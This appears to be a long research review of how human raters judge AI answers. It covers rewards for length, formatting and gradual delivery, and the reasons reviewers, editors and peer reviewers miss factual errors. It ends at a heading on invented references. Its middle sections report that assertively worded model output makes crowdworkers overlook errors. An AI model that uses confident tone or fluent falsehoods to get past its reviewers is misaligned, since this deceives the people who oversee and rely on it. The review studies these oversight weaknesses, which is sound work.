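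In PRISM, participants rated their favourite response on several qualities after each conversation. Longer responses received higher ratings for being factual and informative. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in this rating, and no other text feature had a stronger relation with it. When the researchers measured length relative to the rival responses, the figure was 0.09. The density of numbers and capitalised words, which they had chosen as a sign of factual content, had almost no relation with the rating.

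The researchers did not check which responses were true, so they could not tell whether longer responses were more accurate. Their question also combined two qualities, "factual and informative", and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more factual. Participants rated only the response they had already chosen, so their overall impression may have influenced their ratings of separate qualities, which is known as a halo effect. Someone who liked a long answer for another reason may have called it factual afterwards.

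The researchers tested whether people who said they gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more when scoring. They found practically no relation when they measured the seven qualities from the text, using such signs as numbers and names for factuality. The relation was clearly positive when they instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. For example, people who put factuality first gave relatively higher scores to models that others perceived as factual. That perception may itself depend partly on length.

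Participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback on other conversations rewarded length less, and those who asked for longer answers rewarded it more. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably help predict how much they rewarded length. Their explanations of each choice did not reveal the influence of length either. The importance they gave a quality depended heavily on how well they thought the response did on it, and hardly at all on measured differences in length. A developer who wants to know how much raters reward length therefore has to estimate it from their verdicts.

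### Clinicians and researchers

On MedArena, clinicians submit their own medical questions and compare two models' answers. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 preferences from 357 users. The responses clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the ones they rejected. However, length was not a significant predictor in a regression that included other style features, and the researchers conclude that it does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality.

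That conclusion is too strong because the study has too few votes to show whether length has no influence or a substantial one. The estimate of 0.118 corresponds to 12.5% higher odds, and its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.322, or 38% higher odds. The estimate is larger than the French one, though the two studies scale length differently.

Bold text had a weight of 0.631, which would raise a response's chance of winning an otherwise even match to 65%. Lists had a weight of −0.399, which would lower it to 40%. I would not draw strong conclusions from the difference.

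The researchers counted a list item wherever an asterisk or hyphen came before a space. Bold phrases end with two asterisks, often followed by a space, so if the researchers applied this rule literally, they also counted many bold phrases as list items, and the regression cannot cleanly separate the two.

Only 153 of the preferences came with a written reason. About a third of these reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The median clinician spent 55 seconds evaluating a pair of responses. A typical pair contains about 1,300 words, far more than most people can read in that time. Many clinicians must therefore have judged depth from a partial reading.

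*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) separates length from content more directly. The study analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two scientific answers that cited papers from the same retrieved set. A language model estimated how much of each answer's content was absent from the other. A one-standard-deviation advantage in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. After controlling for content, an advantage in length lowered the chance by 1.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

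This supports the idea that longer answers often win because they have more content. But unique content can be wrong, and an invented finding would count as unique because the other response did not contain it. The raters were also researchers who had access to the cited sources, so length might have affected their votes less even without the additional control. More citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8.

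### Opposite tastes behind one average

A single weight for length can hide opposite preferences among raters. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 always choose the longer answer and 40 always choose the shorter one. The pooled odds are 60 to 40, which looks like a moderate preference for length that none of the raters has.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined response pairs on which raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Excluding cases that involved only ties and slight preferences, raters chose different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, often assigning more than one to a pair.

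Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Format contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, errors contributed to 14% and 24%, and ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth in each. Other causes included literary taste, the level of technical detail and the handling of refusals.

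Developers often treat the minority vote as noise and train on the majority's choice. These results suggest that much of the disagreement is about taste and would remain if everyone read more carefully. However, the figures for errors cover only those that might have divided the raters, so they leave out any false claim that everyone missed.

The PRISM reanalysis suggests that roughly 9% of participants would generally score the shorter answer higher. This estimate assumes that the weights people give to length follow a bell curve. The average weight was 0.23, measured against the spread of each person's own scores, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. It is hard to tell which participants prefer shorter answers, because feature weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those estimated from the other half.

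### Bias or a fair response to quality

The regressions fit two explanations. Length and bold text may sway raters whatever the answer contains, in which case controlling for style removes a bias. Alternatively, better answers may tend to be longer and better organised, so controlling for style would discount part of what makes them better.

The second explanation has a lot in its favour. A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, and bold text can help a reader find the important part. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average, though the participants were studying material, not choosing between answers. On Compar:IA, higher-rated models also tend to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This correlation could arise because good models organise their answers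 well or because voters overrate models for their formatting.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that have right answers. If style control removed only bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with these benchmarks than the raw ranking does. Adjusting for formatting instead lowered the correlation slightly on all seven, although every difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a broad index of capability covering 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for everything.

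This counts against the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability, but it does not show that the votes are unbiased. Several of the models whose rankings changed most were missing from the main comparison. Science and programming benchmarks also measure something different from what most visitors ask for, so an arena ranking could become fairer without agreeing more closely with those benchmarks. The researchers recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right because nobody can currently say which is more accurate.

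Loading time shows how a weight estimated from observational data can mislead. Scale AI found that users preferred responses that took longer to load, and suggested that users associate waiting with deeper thought. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested a similar idea on Compar:IA, using delays caused by congestion at the companies that host the models. These delays were unrelated to answer quality, and slower answers gained no detectable advantage. The pattern in Scale AI's data may therefore have come from slower models writing better answers.

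The same study also provides the clearest evidence that presentation can change a verdict when the text is identical. From March 2026, Compar:IA sometimes saved money by reusing a stored answer when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered. It chose at random whether to show a new answer, which appeared gradually, or the stored one, which appeared almost at once. For the same prompt, showing a stored answer instead of a new one lowered the answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Across 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once.

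Visitors could also attach descriptions to their votes. When the same text appeared all at once rather than gradually, they were 23.2 points less likely to call it complete and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. The increase in "incorrect" ratings is hard to defend as a response to quality. The drop in "complete" ratings might partly reflect how people read, since they may skim text that appears all at once but follow text that appears at a readable pace.

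The experiment varied delivery, so we cannot assume that bold text or length has the same effect. For a comparable test of formatting, Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing randomly chosen visitors the same answer with and without its bold text and headings. Length is harder to test because adding words without content produces padding, and raters who reject padding may still have good reason to prefer a longer answer that tells them more.

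## Why reviewers miss factual errors

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not whether they noticed its mistakes. Hosking and colleagues studied both preferences and error detection. Their experiments suggest that reviewers miss errors because checking takes effort and because their overall impression of an answer influences their judgment. Research on airport screening and medical images suggests that people are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

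### Separate groups for scores and errors

The first experiment used requests to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or answer a "how to" question. The responses came from Falcon 40B Instruct, MPT 30B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command model, and the researchers added the human-written texts from the original datasets. In all, crowdworkers judged 900 texts.

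One group scored the texts by whatever criteria they thought important, and another marked ten types of error: refusals, ignored format instructions, repetition, factual mistakes, harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting as if the chatbot were a person, irrelevance, misrepresenting the request (which the researchers call inconsistency), and self-contradiction. Keeping the groups separate mattered because going through the list changed what people cared about. Those who labelled errors also gave overall scores, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did.

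The researchers related the scores to the errors using a lasso regression, which reduces weak effects to zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero effects. Factual mistakes and inconsistency both lowered scores much less than refusal did.

The weight for factual mistakes is probably too small because the crowdworkers' labels were unreliable, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people care little about facts. Suppose the rates from the second experiment, where crowdworkers marked errors in 4.3% of responses and the researchers found them in 20.3%, also held in the first, and every real error lowered the score by the same amount. If all the crowdworkers' marks were right, about 17% of the unmarked responses would still contain errors, and the estimated weight would be about 17% too small. If half of the marks were wrong, it would be about 70% too small.

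### Overall impressions spread to single judgments

Some of the crowdworkers' marks were certainly doubtful. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two responses with a response the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They also correctly marked it more often as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request.

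When a response described the wrong product, crowdworkers marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in it. Yet a description of the wrong product can be true, and their instructions were to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a crowdworker quickly decides that a response is bad and then expects it to contain errors of every kind.

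Perhaps some crowdworkers took "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this request". That would explain the extra factual marks without any halo effect, but it less easily explains the extra marks for self-contradiction. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not rise, so in this test the bad impression did not affect how reviewers marked some of the errors that are easiest to see.

The second experiment tested whether a good impression hides errors. The researchers dropped the human-written texts, added Llama 2 13B Chat, and gave the models hidden instructions about style. These were to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 responses. The table compares their marks with the researchers' own, excluding refusals. Its last column divides the first percentage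 by the second. The result is roughly the largest share of errors the crowdworkers could have found, assuming all their marks were correct.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Largest possible share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
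| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

Crowdworkers marked three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, although the researchers found half as many in the cautious ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Complexity had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers marked. The researchers labelled only about 60 responses in each style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses and isn't evidence that assertive answers contain more errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

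Crowdworkers also missed more repetition when responses were assertive. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For responses written without any style instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. People can notice repetition without looking anything up, so the assertive tone must do more than make facts harder to check. It may make people less inclined to look for faults or to report them. Tone did not significantly change how often crowdworkers marked problems with irrelevance, formatting or self-contradiction.

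Assertive and cautious responses also make different claims, which makes them harder to compare. Cases in which the text stays the same provide better evidence. For example, Compar:IA visitors more often called answers incorrect when the text appeared all at once. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes an experiment in which experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. In both cases, something outside the text changed people's judgment, though neither experiment measured how many errors people found.

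### Poor discrimination and reluctance to flag

A reviewer can miss a false claim because it seems just like a true one, or because she finds it slightly suspicious but wants stronger evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, distinguishes these two causes.

The theory assumes that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer flags the claim if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. False claims arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The hit rate H is another name for the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true claims she flags. Then

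d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Discrimination, d′, is how much more suspicion false claims arouse on average than true ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the reviewer is neutral and positive when she tends to let claims pass.

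A reviewer who flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. A second reviewer who flags 40% and 4% has a d′ of −0.25 + 1.75, or 1.50. They are almost equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but their criteria are 0.51 and 1.00. The second reviewer misses more errors because she is more reluctant to flag claims.

Two reviewers can have nearly the same accuracy even if one misses many more errors. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. The first reviewer finds 12 errors and wrongly flags 8 true claims, so she judges 84 claims correctly. The second finds 8 errors and wrongly flags about 3 true claims, so she judges about 85 correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that when people make decisions with AI assistance, two designs can produce the same accuracy while changing how much evidence people require.

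A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible can do best by being reluctant to flag claims. If one claim in ten is false and d′ is 1.5, the theory implies that she should flag only 24% of the false claims and about 1% of the true ones. She would then be right about 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the reviewer who catches 60% of the errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice and reaches a related conclusion, that a general tendency to accept an AI's advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Paying reviewers for accuracy may therefore encourage them to flag so little that they miss most of the errors.

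The remedy depends on which problem a reviewer has. Someone with a low d′ needs more knowledge, better evidence or more time. Someone with a high criterion could find more errors right away by flagging more readily, but would also raise more false alarms. The figures from Hosking and colleagues cannot be used to tell which problem their crowdworkers had, because the share of responses marked as wrong mixes hits with false alarms. The hidden repetition weakly suggests that an assertive tone raises the criterion.

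### Checking takes effort, and access to the answer is not enough

Hosking and colleagues told their error annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid 60 pence per pair of responses, and the typical crowdworker earned more than £13 an hour, so each pair took less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds on average. In that time the crowdworker had to read the request and both responses and look for ten types of error in each. That left hardly any time to look things up, which probably explains many of the missed errors.

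People may miss factual errors even when they can easily check for them and are rewarded for reporting them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning a science or mathematics topic online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. The learners had an online textbook and could use search engines. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it. Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News, the news service of the Stevens Institute of Technology.

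Some learners may have noticed errors without pressing the button, so the share of errors noticed could be higher than 15%. Still, the textbook and the bonus did not solve the problem. One likely reason is that people search only once they are suspicious, and learners have little basis for suspicion. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), lists the explanations from earlier research: learners trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, and put short-term gains first.

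Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of whom used LLMs. About two thirds of the users said they had come across false statements made up by a model. Of those who explained how they had recognised them, 58% mentioned poor content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. These signs help people catch obvious errors, but a wrong date in a well-written paragraph gives no such sign, and people who miss it will not mention it in a survey.

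Medical knowledge may help reviewers catch medical errors less than one would hope. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a test in which medical trainees recognised AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% on complex clinical material. If half of the items were false, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Accuracy alone does not show whether the trainees believed too many false statements or rejected too many true ones.

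*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides both rates, in an experiment that removed much of the effort of checking. The researchers built a system on Gemini 3 Flash that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, including factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 videos and gave their own scores. They then saw the system's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the system's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable after screening. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

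The experts had already watched the videos and formed their own opinions, and the researchers had discarded any planted error that a person could not recognise from the video alone. The experts still caught only 44% of the planted errors, and they wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores.

These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a criterion of 0.72. With that d′, if a planted error were paired at random with a correct score, the error would arouse more suspicion about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 77%, from the full range of agreement ratings, so the simple theory fits these data fairly well. The experts could tell good scores from bad ones, but not reliably, and they leaned towards accepting the scores. With the same discrimination but a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and rejected about 29% of the correct scores.

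The experiment shows that reviewers can miss errors even after doing most of the work needed to find them. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because scores for pacing or visual design are partly a matter of opinion. An expert may accept a score two points from her own as another reasonable view, but a false date is harder to defend as a difference of opinion.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

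Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a target in a picture miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reducing the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while d′, a measure of their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be an overestimate, but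 almost any new study is likely to find a shift in the same direction. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

False claims in AI text may be much rarer than error rates for whole responses make them seem. If each response makes ten claims, and one response in five contains a single false claim while the rest contain none, only 2% of the claims are false. An annotator checking claims one by one will approve dozens of true ones between errors.

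Adding reviewers does not necessarily reduce missed errors, because when errors are rare, all the reviewers become more likely to miss them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

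The arithmetic is simple. If each of three people has a probability p of being right about an item, and their answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote is a bad way to combine the verdicts of reviewers who each catch less than half of the errors, because it catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would. If three reviewers each independently caught 15% of errors, like the learners with the textbook, the majority would catch only 6%.

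These experiments all used images, so applying them to claims in a text takes some inference. The shift in criterion might also be smaller for people who review AI outputs, because they seldom learn whether a judgment was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger, by almost one standard deviation, when people learned after every item whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and people became more willing to put things in a category as it became rarer.

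However, the students who missed half of the cancerous cells received no feedback during the main part of the experiment either, though they knew in advance what proportion of the cells was cancerous. It seems that expecting problems to be rare can be enough to make people reluctant to report them, and a reviewer who has seen a chatbot give hundreds of good answers will expect errors to be rare.

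Epping and colleagues tested the role of experience directly on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. A fifth of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. Participants also labeled images with known answers and received feedback on them. When a fifth of these feedback images were cancerous too, participants missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells that needed labels, and their false alarm rate was about 10 to 15%. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, even though the cells that needed labels had not changed.

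*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to fix the problem, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. This is what one would expect if the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target but did not improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

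The DiagnosUs results also suggest that people often have useful doubts that yes-or-no answers don't record. When a fifth of the feedback images were cancerous, a majority of nine yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous. Epping and colleagues averaged nine of these estimates and used the images with known answers to correct for the tendency to guess too low. The corrected averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

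Reluctance may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention. A distracted reviewer's results can look much like a reluctant one's. Suppose again that a reviewer flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If her mind wanders during a third of the claims and she flags none of those, her rates drop to 40% and 6.7%. If she stays attentive but raises her threshold for flagging until she catches 40% of false claims, her false-alarm rate drops to about 4%. Among 300 true claims, she would raise 20 false alarms in the first case and about 12 in the second, a difference that is hard to detect in a single reviewer's work.

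## What professional editors and expert reviewers correct and overlook

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers, students or ordinary users. Editors and peer reviewers have training, and many also know the subject of the texts they check. Experienced writers give more of their effort to argument and structure than beginners do. There is much less evidence that they are good at finding false statements.

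### Words, meaning and structure

*Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists and editors. Each person wrote three essays, rewrote each one twice, and suggested revisions to someone else's composition. Sommers classified the changes by operation (deleting, substituting, adding or reordering) and by level, from single words to whole ideas. She also interviewed the writers to learn what concerned them most.

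The students mostly swapped words. They noticed repeated words but not repeated points, so they sometimes replaced a repeated word with a synonym and left the repeated point in place. *Revision*, Guislain's 1988 review of the early research, reports that the experienced writers made changes at every level and used revision to find the shape of their argument.

In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a classification that separates changes to the surface of a text from changes to its meaning. The table follows Guislain's account, with an invented example of each type.

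| Type of change | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Corrects spelling, tense, punctuation or format | "recieve" becomes "receive" |
| Meaning-preserving | Rewords without changing the content | "begin" becomes "start" |
| Microstructure | Changes the content, but not enough to alter a summary | "opened in 1899" becomes "opened in 1889" |
| Macrostructure | Changes the content enough to alter a summary | A recommendation to buy becomes a recommendation to wait |

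Correcting a date takes as few keystrokes as correcting a spelling mistake, but it changes what the text claims and requires information that the text may not contain.

Faigley and Witte compared how six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults revised essays. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes to their own essays than the advanced students made to theirs, but when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more macrostructure changes than a beginner would.

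The groups were small, though Sommers's results support the same conclusion. The researchers counted the changes people made, but an editor can reorganise an entire essay and still miss a wrong date. Without a list of the problems in each text, the researchers could not measure what share of them people caught.

The number of changes is also a poor guide to the quality of the result. Guislain describes an experiment in which Lillian Bridwell had 100 pupils in their last year of school write an essay and revise it in a second class period. Surface- and word-level changes made up 57% of their revisions. One of the least revised essays received high ratings for quality, and the most heavily revised ones ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

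John Hayes, Linda Flower and colleagues looked for the reasons for these differences by having people think aloud while they revised. In the model they published in 1987, a reviser first decides what the task involves, then reads the text and compares it with a set of criteria. A reviser who notices a problem may sense only vaguely that something is wrong or may be able to say exactly what it is. The reviser then ignores the problem, puts it off, looks for more information, or changes the text.

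Readers find spelling mistakes by decoding words, incoherence by working out the gist, and factual errors by drawing on knowledge of the world. Novices were less likely than experts to work out the gist, infer the writer's intentions or consider what the audience needed. These three skills help an editor with structure and clarity, but not with checking facts such as the date a tower opened.

Looking for more information also comes late in this sequence, after the reviser has noticed a problem. The learners who had an online textbook may rarely have reached that step.

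### An editor hired for style will fix style

Beginners and experts revise differently partly because they have different ideas of what revision is. Wallace and Hayes (1991), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, gave two groups of first-year students the same text. One group received eight minutes of instruction on how to revise a text as a whole, and the other was asked only to make the text better. The instructed students made significantly more whole-text revisions and produced significantly better texts. Hayes, Hatch and colleagues, in *Better Revision in Eight Minutes*, obtained a similar result when students revised their own drafts of college application letters.

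Nobody learns to write in eight minutes, so the students must already have had much of the ability and not realised that the task called for it. Guislain cites a 1979 survey of 248 first-year students that suggests why they hadn't realised. In it, 70% said that teachers had seldom or never required them to revise beyond correcting errors.

An editor's corrections partly reflect what they were asked to do. If an editor hired to improve the style of AI-written paragraphs makes no factual corrections, we can't tell whether they would have found false claims if asked to look for them. But some of the editors who worked on Nvidia's dataset ignored the written feedback and fixed what they thought needed fixing.

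Telling editors to check facts should lead them to check more facts, but it may not work as quickly as telling students to improve structure. Editors have to find a source for each claim, whereas students can judge structure from the page.

Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, came closer to measuring detection because they used texts with known types of problem. They gave 35 secondary-school students and eight teachers of French four narrative texts with problems at three levels, from surface to macrostructure. The two groups made different numbers of corrections. But narratives usually contain few checkable claims, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of fact-checking ability.

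### How proofreading changes reading

The task also affects how people read from one word to the next. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, tracked people's eyes while they read sentences for understanding and then while they proofread. The errors were nonwords in one experiment, such as "trcak" for "track", and real words in the wrong place in another, such as "trial" for "trail".

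Readers normally spend longer on rare words and on words that are hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. The extra time for rare words increased both when people proofread for misspellings that aren't words, such as "trcak", and when they proofread for real words in the wrong place, such as "trial". The extra time for unpredictable words increased only when they were looking for real words in the wrong place. This makes sense, because a reader can reject "trcak" without understanding the sentence but has to compare "trial" with the words around it.

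Readers can also skip processing a task doesn't need. In an earlier experiment that Schotter and colleagues cite, people reading for understanding spent an extra 53 milliseconds on rare words. When they searched a passage for a particular word, the difference shrank to 1 millisecond. Other researchers have found that the difference disappears or weakens when people's minds wander while their eyes keep moving along the lines.

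A factual error can pass every check that these proofreaders needed to make. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is spelled correctly and its date fits the context, but the tower opened in 1889. Schotter and colleagues used only misspellings, so their experiments do not show how people read when they are looking for false claims. The experiments do suggest that people concentrate on the checks their task requires, which may not include checking dates.

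### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Journals choose peer reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, an advantage most editors lack. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how much this helps, using a trial with 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They removed the authors' names from three reports of randomised controlled trials and planted errors in them. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, each report contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

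On average, reviewers found 2.6 to about 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%, depending on the report. For the report with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so reviewers differed widely.

A manuscript often contains the evidence reviewers need to find major flaws in a trial. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, which cites the experiment, advises them to check things they can look for there, such as whether the researchers allocated patients at random, concealed the allocation, and followed up enough of the patients. The need to search elsewhere is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low detection rate, and reviewers could well miss more errors in claims that do require a search.

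Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Journals ask reviewers to judge a paper, not to list all its mistakes, and a reviewer who has found three serious flaws already has enough reason to recommend rejection. A developer who counts errors in AI output, however, needs a complete list.

The BMJ researchers also tested the effect of training on reviewers. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints and open peer review, both groups of trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training did not change how long reviewers took, and it made them more likely to recommend rejection. They may have learned where to look, or they may have become more willing to criticise. To tell which, we would need to know how often they reported errors that weren't there.

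A journal can use several reviewers and act on a flaw that only one of them reports. If each reviewer independently found 30% of the errors, two would together find 51% and three would find 66%. Real reviewers probably tend to miss the same difficult errors, so adding reviewers would help less than this.

### What newspapers have to correct

Newspaper corrections record mistakes that got past professional editors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023.

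| Type of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | Washington State for Oregon State |
| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | A surname with one character wrong |
| Other wrong word | 41 | Sales for operating profit |
| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million yen |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | Two tons for 20,000 tons |
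| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon |
| Wrong phrase | 30 | "Imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticised KPMG" |
| Grammatical error | 4 | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" |

Of the 234 corrections, 200 involve a wrong word or number, and many of these errors are plausible in context. If an article confuses a company's sales with its operating profit, for example, an editor would need the company's accounts, or a good memory of them, to notice.

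Grammatical errors account for under 2% of printed corrections. Editors may catch nearly all of them before publication, but newspapers may also not print corrections for errors as minor as a misplaced comma. There is no count of the errors editors removed before publication, so these figures show which kinds of errors escaped editing but not what share of all errors did.

The errors that escape editors also seem to be hard for a language model to find. Iwamoto and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without access to outside sources. When they planted errors in news articles by automatically replacing words, the model marked 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were indeed wrong, for a combined score of 52%. On 147 real errors, it scored only 17%. One likely reason is that Nikkei's editors had already removed the easier errors.

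### How machine errors differ from human slips

Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for the same types of error in 620 wrong answers from language models, of which 245 were answers to general-knowledge questions and 375 should have been numbers. Only one contained a wrong character with the same sound, a wrong number of digits, or a wrong unit or period. These three types made up 49 of the Nikkei corrections, or 21%. The models' wrong numbers usually had the same number of digits as the correct ones. Their wrong names were often of the same kind as the correct ones, such as one former prime minister for another.

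The comparison is rough, because answers to questions are much shorter than newspaper articles and the 375 numerical answers came from a dataset whose creators had deliberately induced the errors. But the difference is plausible. People type the wrong character or leave out "thousand", and the result can be absurd enough for an editor to notice. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a record human body weight of 635 grams, which a reader can recognise as wrong without knowing the true figure. When a model names the wrong prime minister, the reader has to know or look up the right one to notice the error.

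Slips of this kind may also alert editors to other errors. A misspelt name in a reporter's draft gives an editor reason to suspect the rest of the paragraph, but a fluent machine draft can be wrong without looking careless anywhere. None of these studies tested whether editors use slips this way.

Eye movements are also unlikely to give much warning of false claims. When He and colleagues showed students short machine-written texts, the students looked slightly longer at words that a language model rated as less predictable, but the correlation was only 0.072. A model usually makes false claims using words it rates as highly probable, so little in the wording slows readers down.

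The assignment probably also influences how editors review machine text, because its effect depends on what the reader is trying to do, not on who wrote the draft. It is less clear that editors would divide their effort between surface and structure in the same way. AI drafts tend to have clean spelling and tidy headings, which leaves less to correct for an editor who focuses on the surface. That editor might use the time saved to check claims, or might conclude that the draft is nearly finished. Researchers could test this by giving editors two versions of the same article, one with errors typical of people and one with errors typical of models.

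Some people who correct machine output have better evidence for judging it. A translator can compare each sentence of a machine translation with the original, and a programmer can run generated code to see if it works. Researchers have tracked people's eyes while they read and corrected machine translations, but He and colleagues note that this work has mainly concerned translation quality, the effort of correcting, and how readers receive the result. Effort is a poor measure of the share of errors translators catch, because a translator may pass quickly over a fluent sentence that reverses the meaning of the original.

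### Invented references that survive expert review

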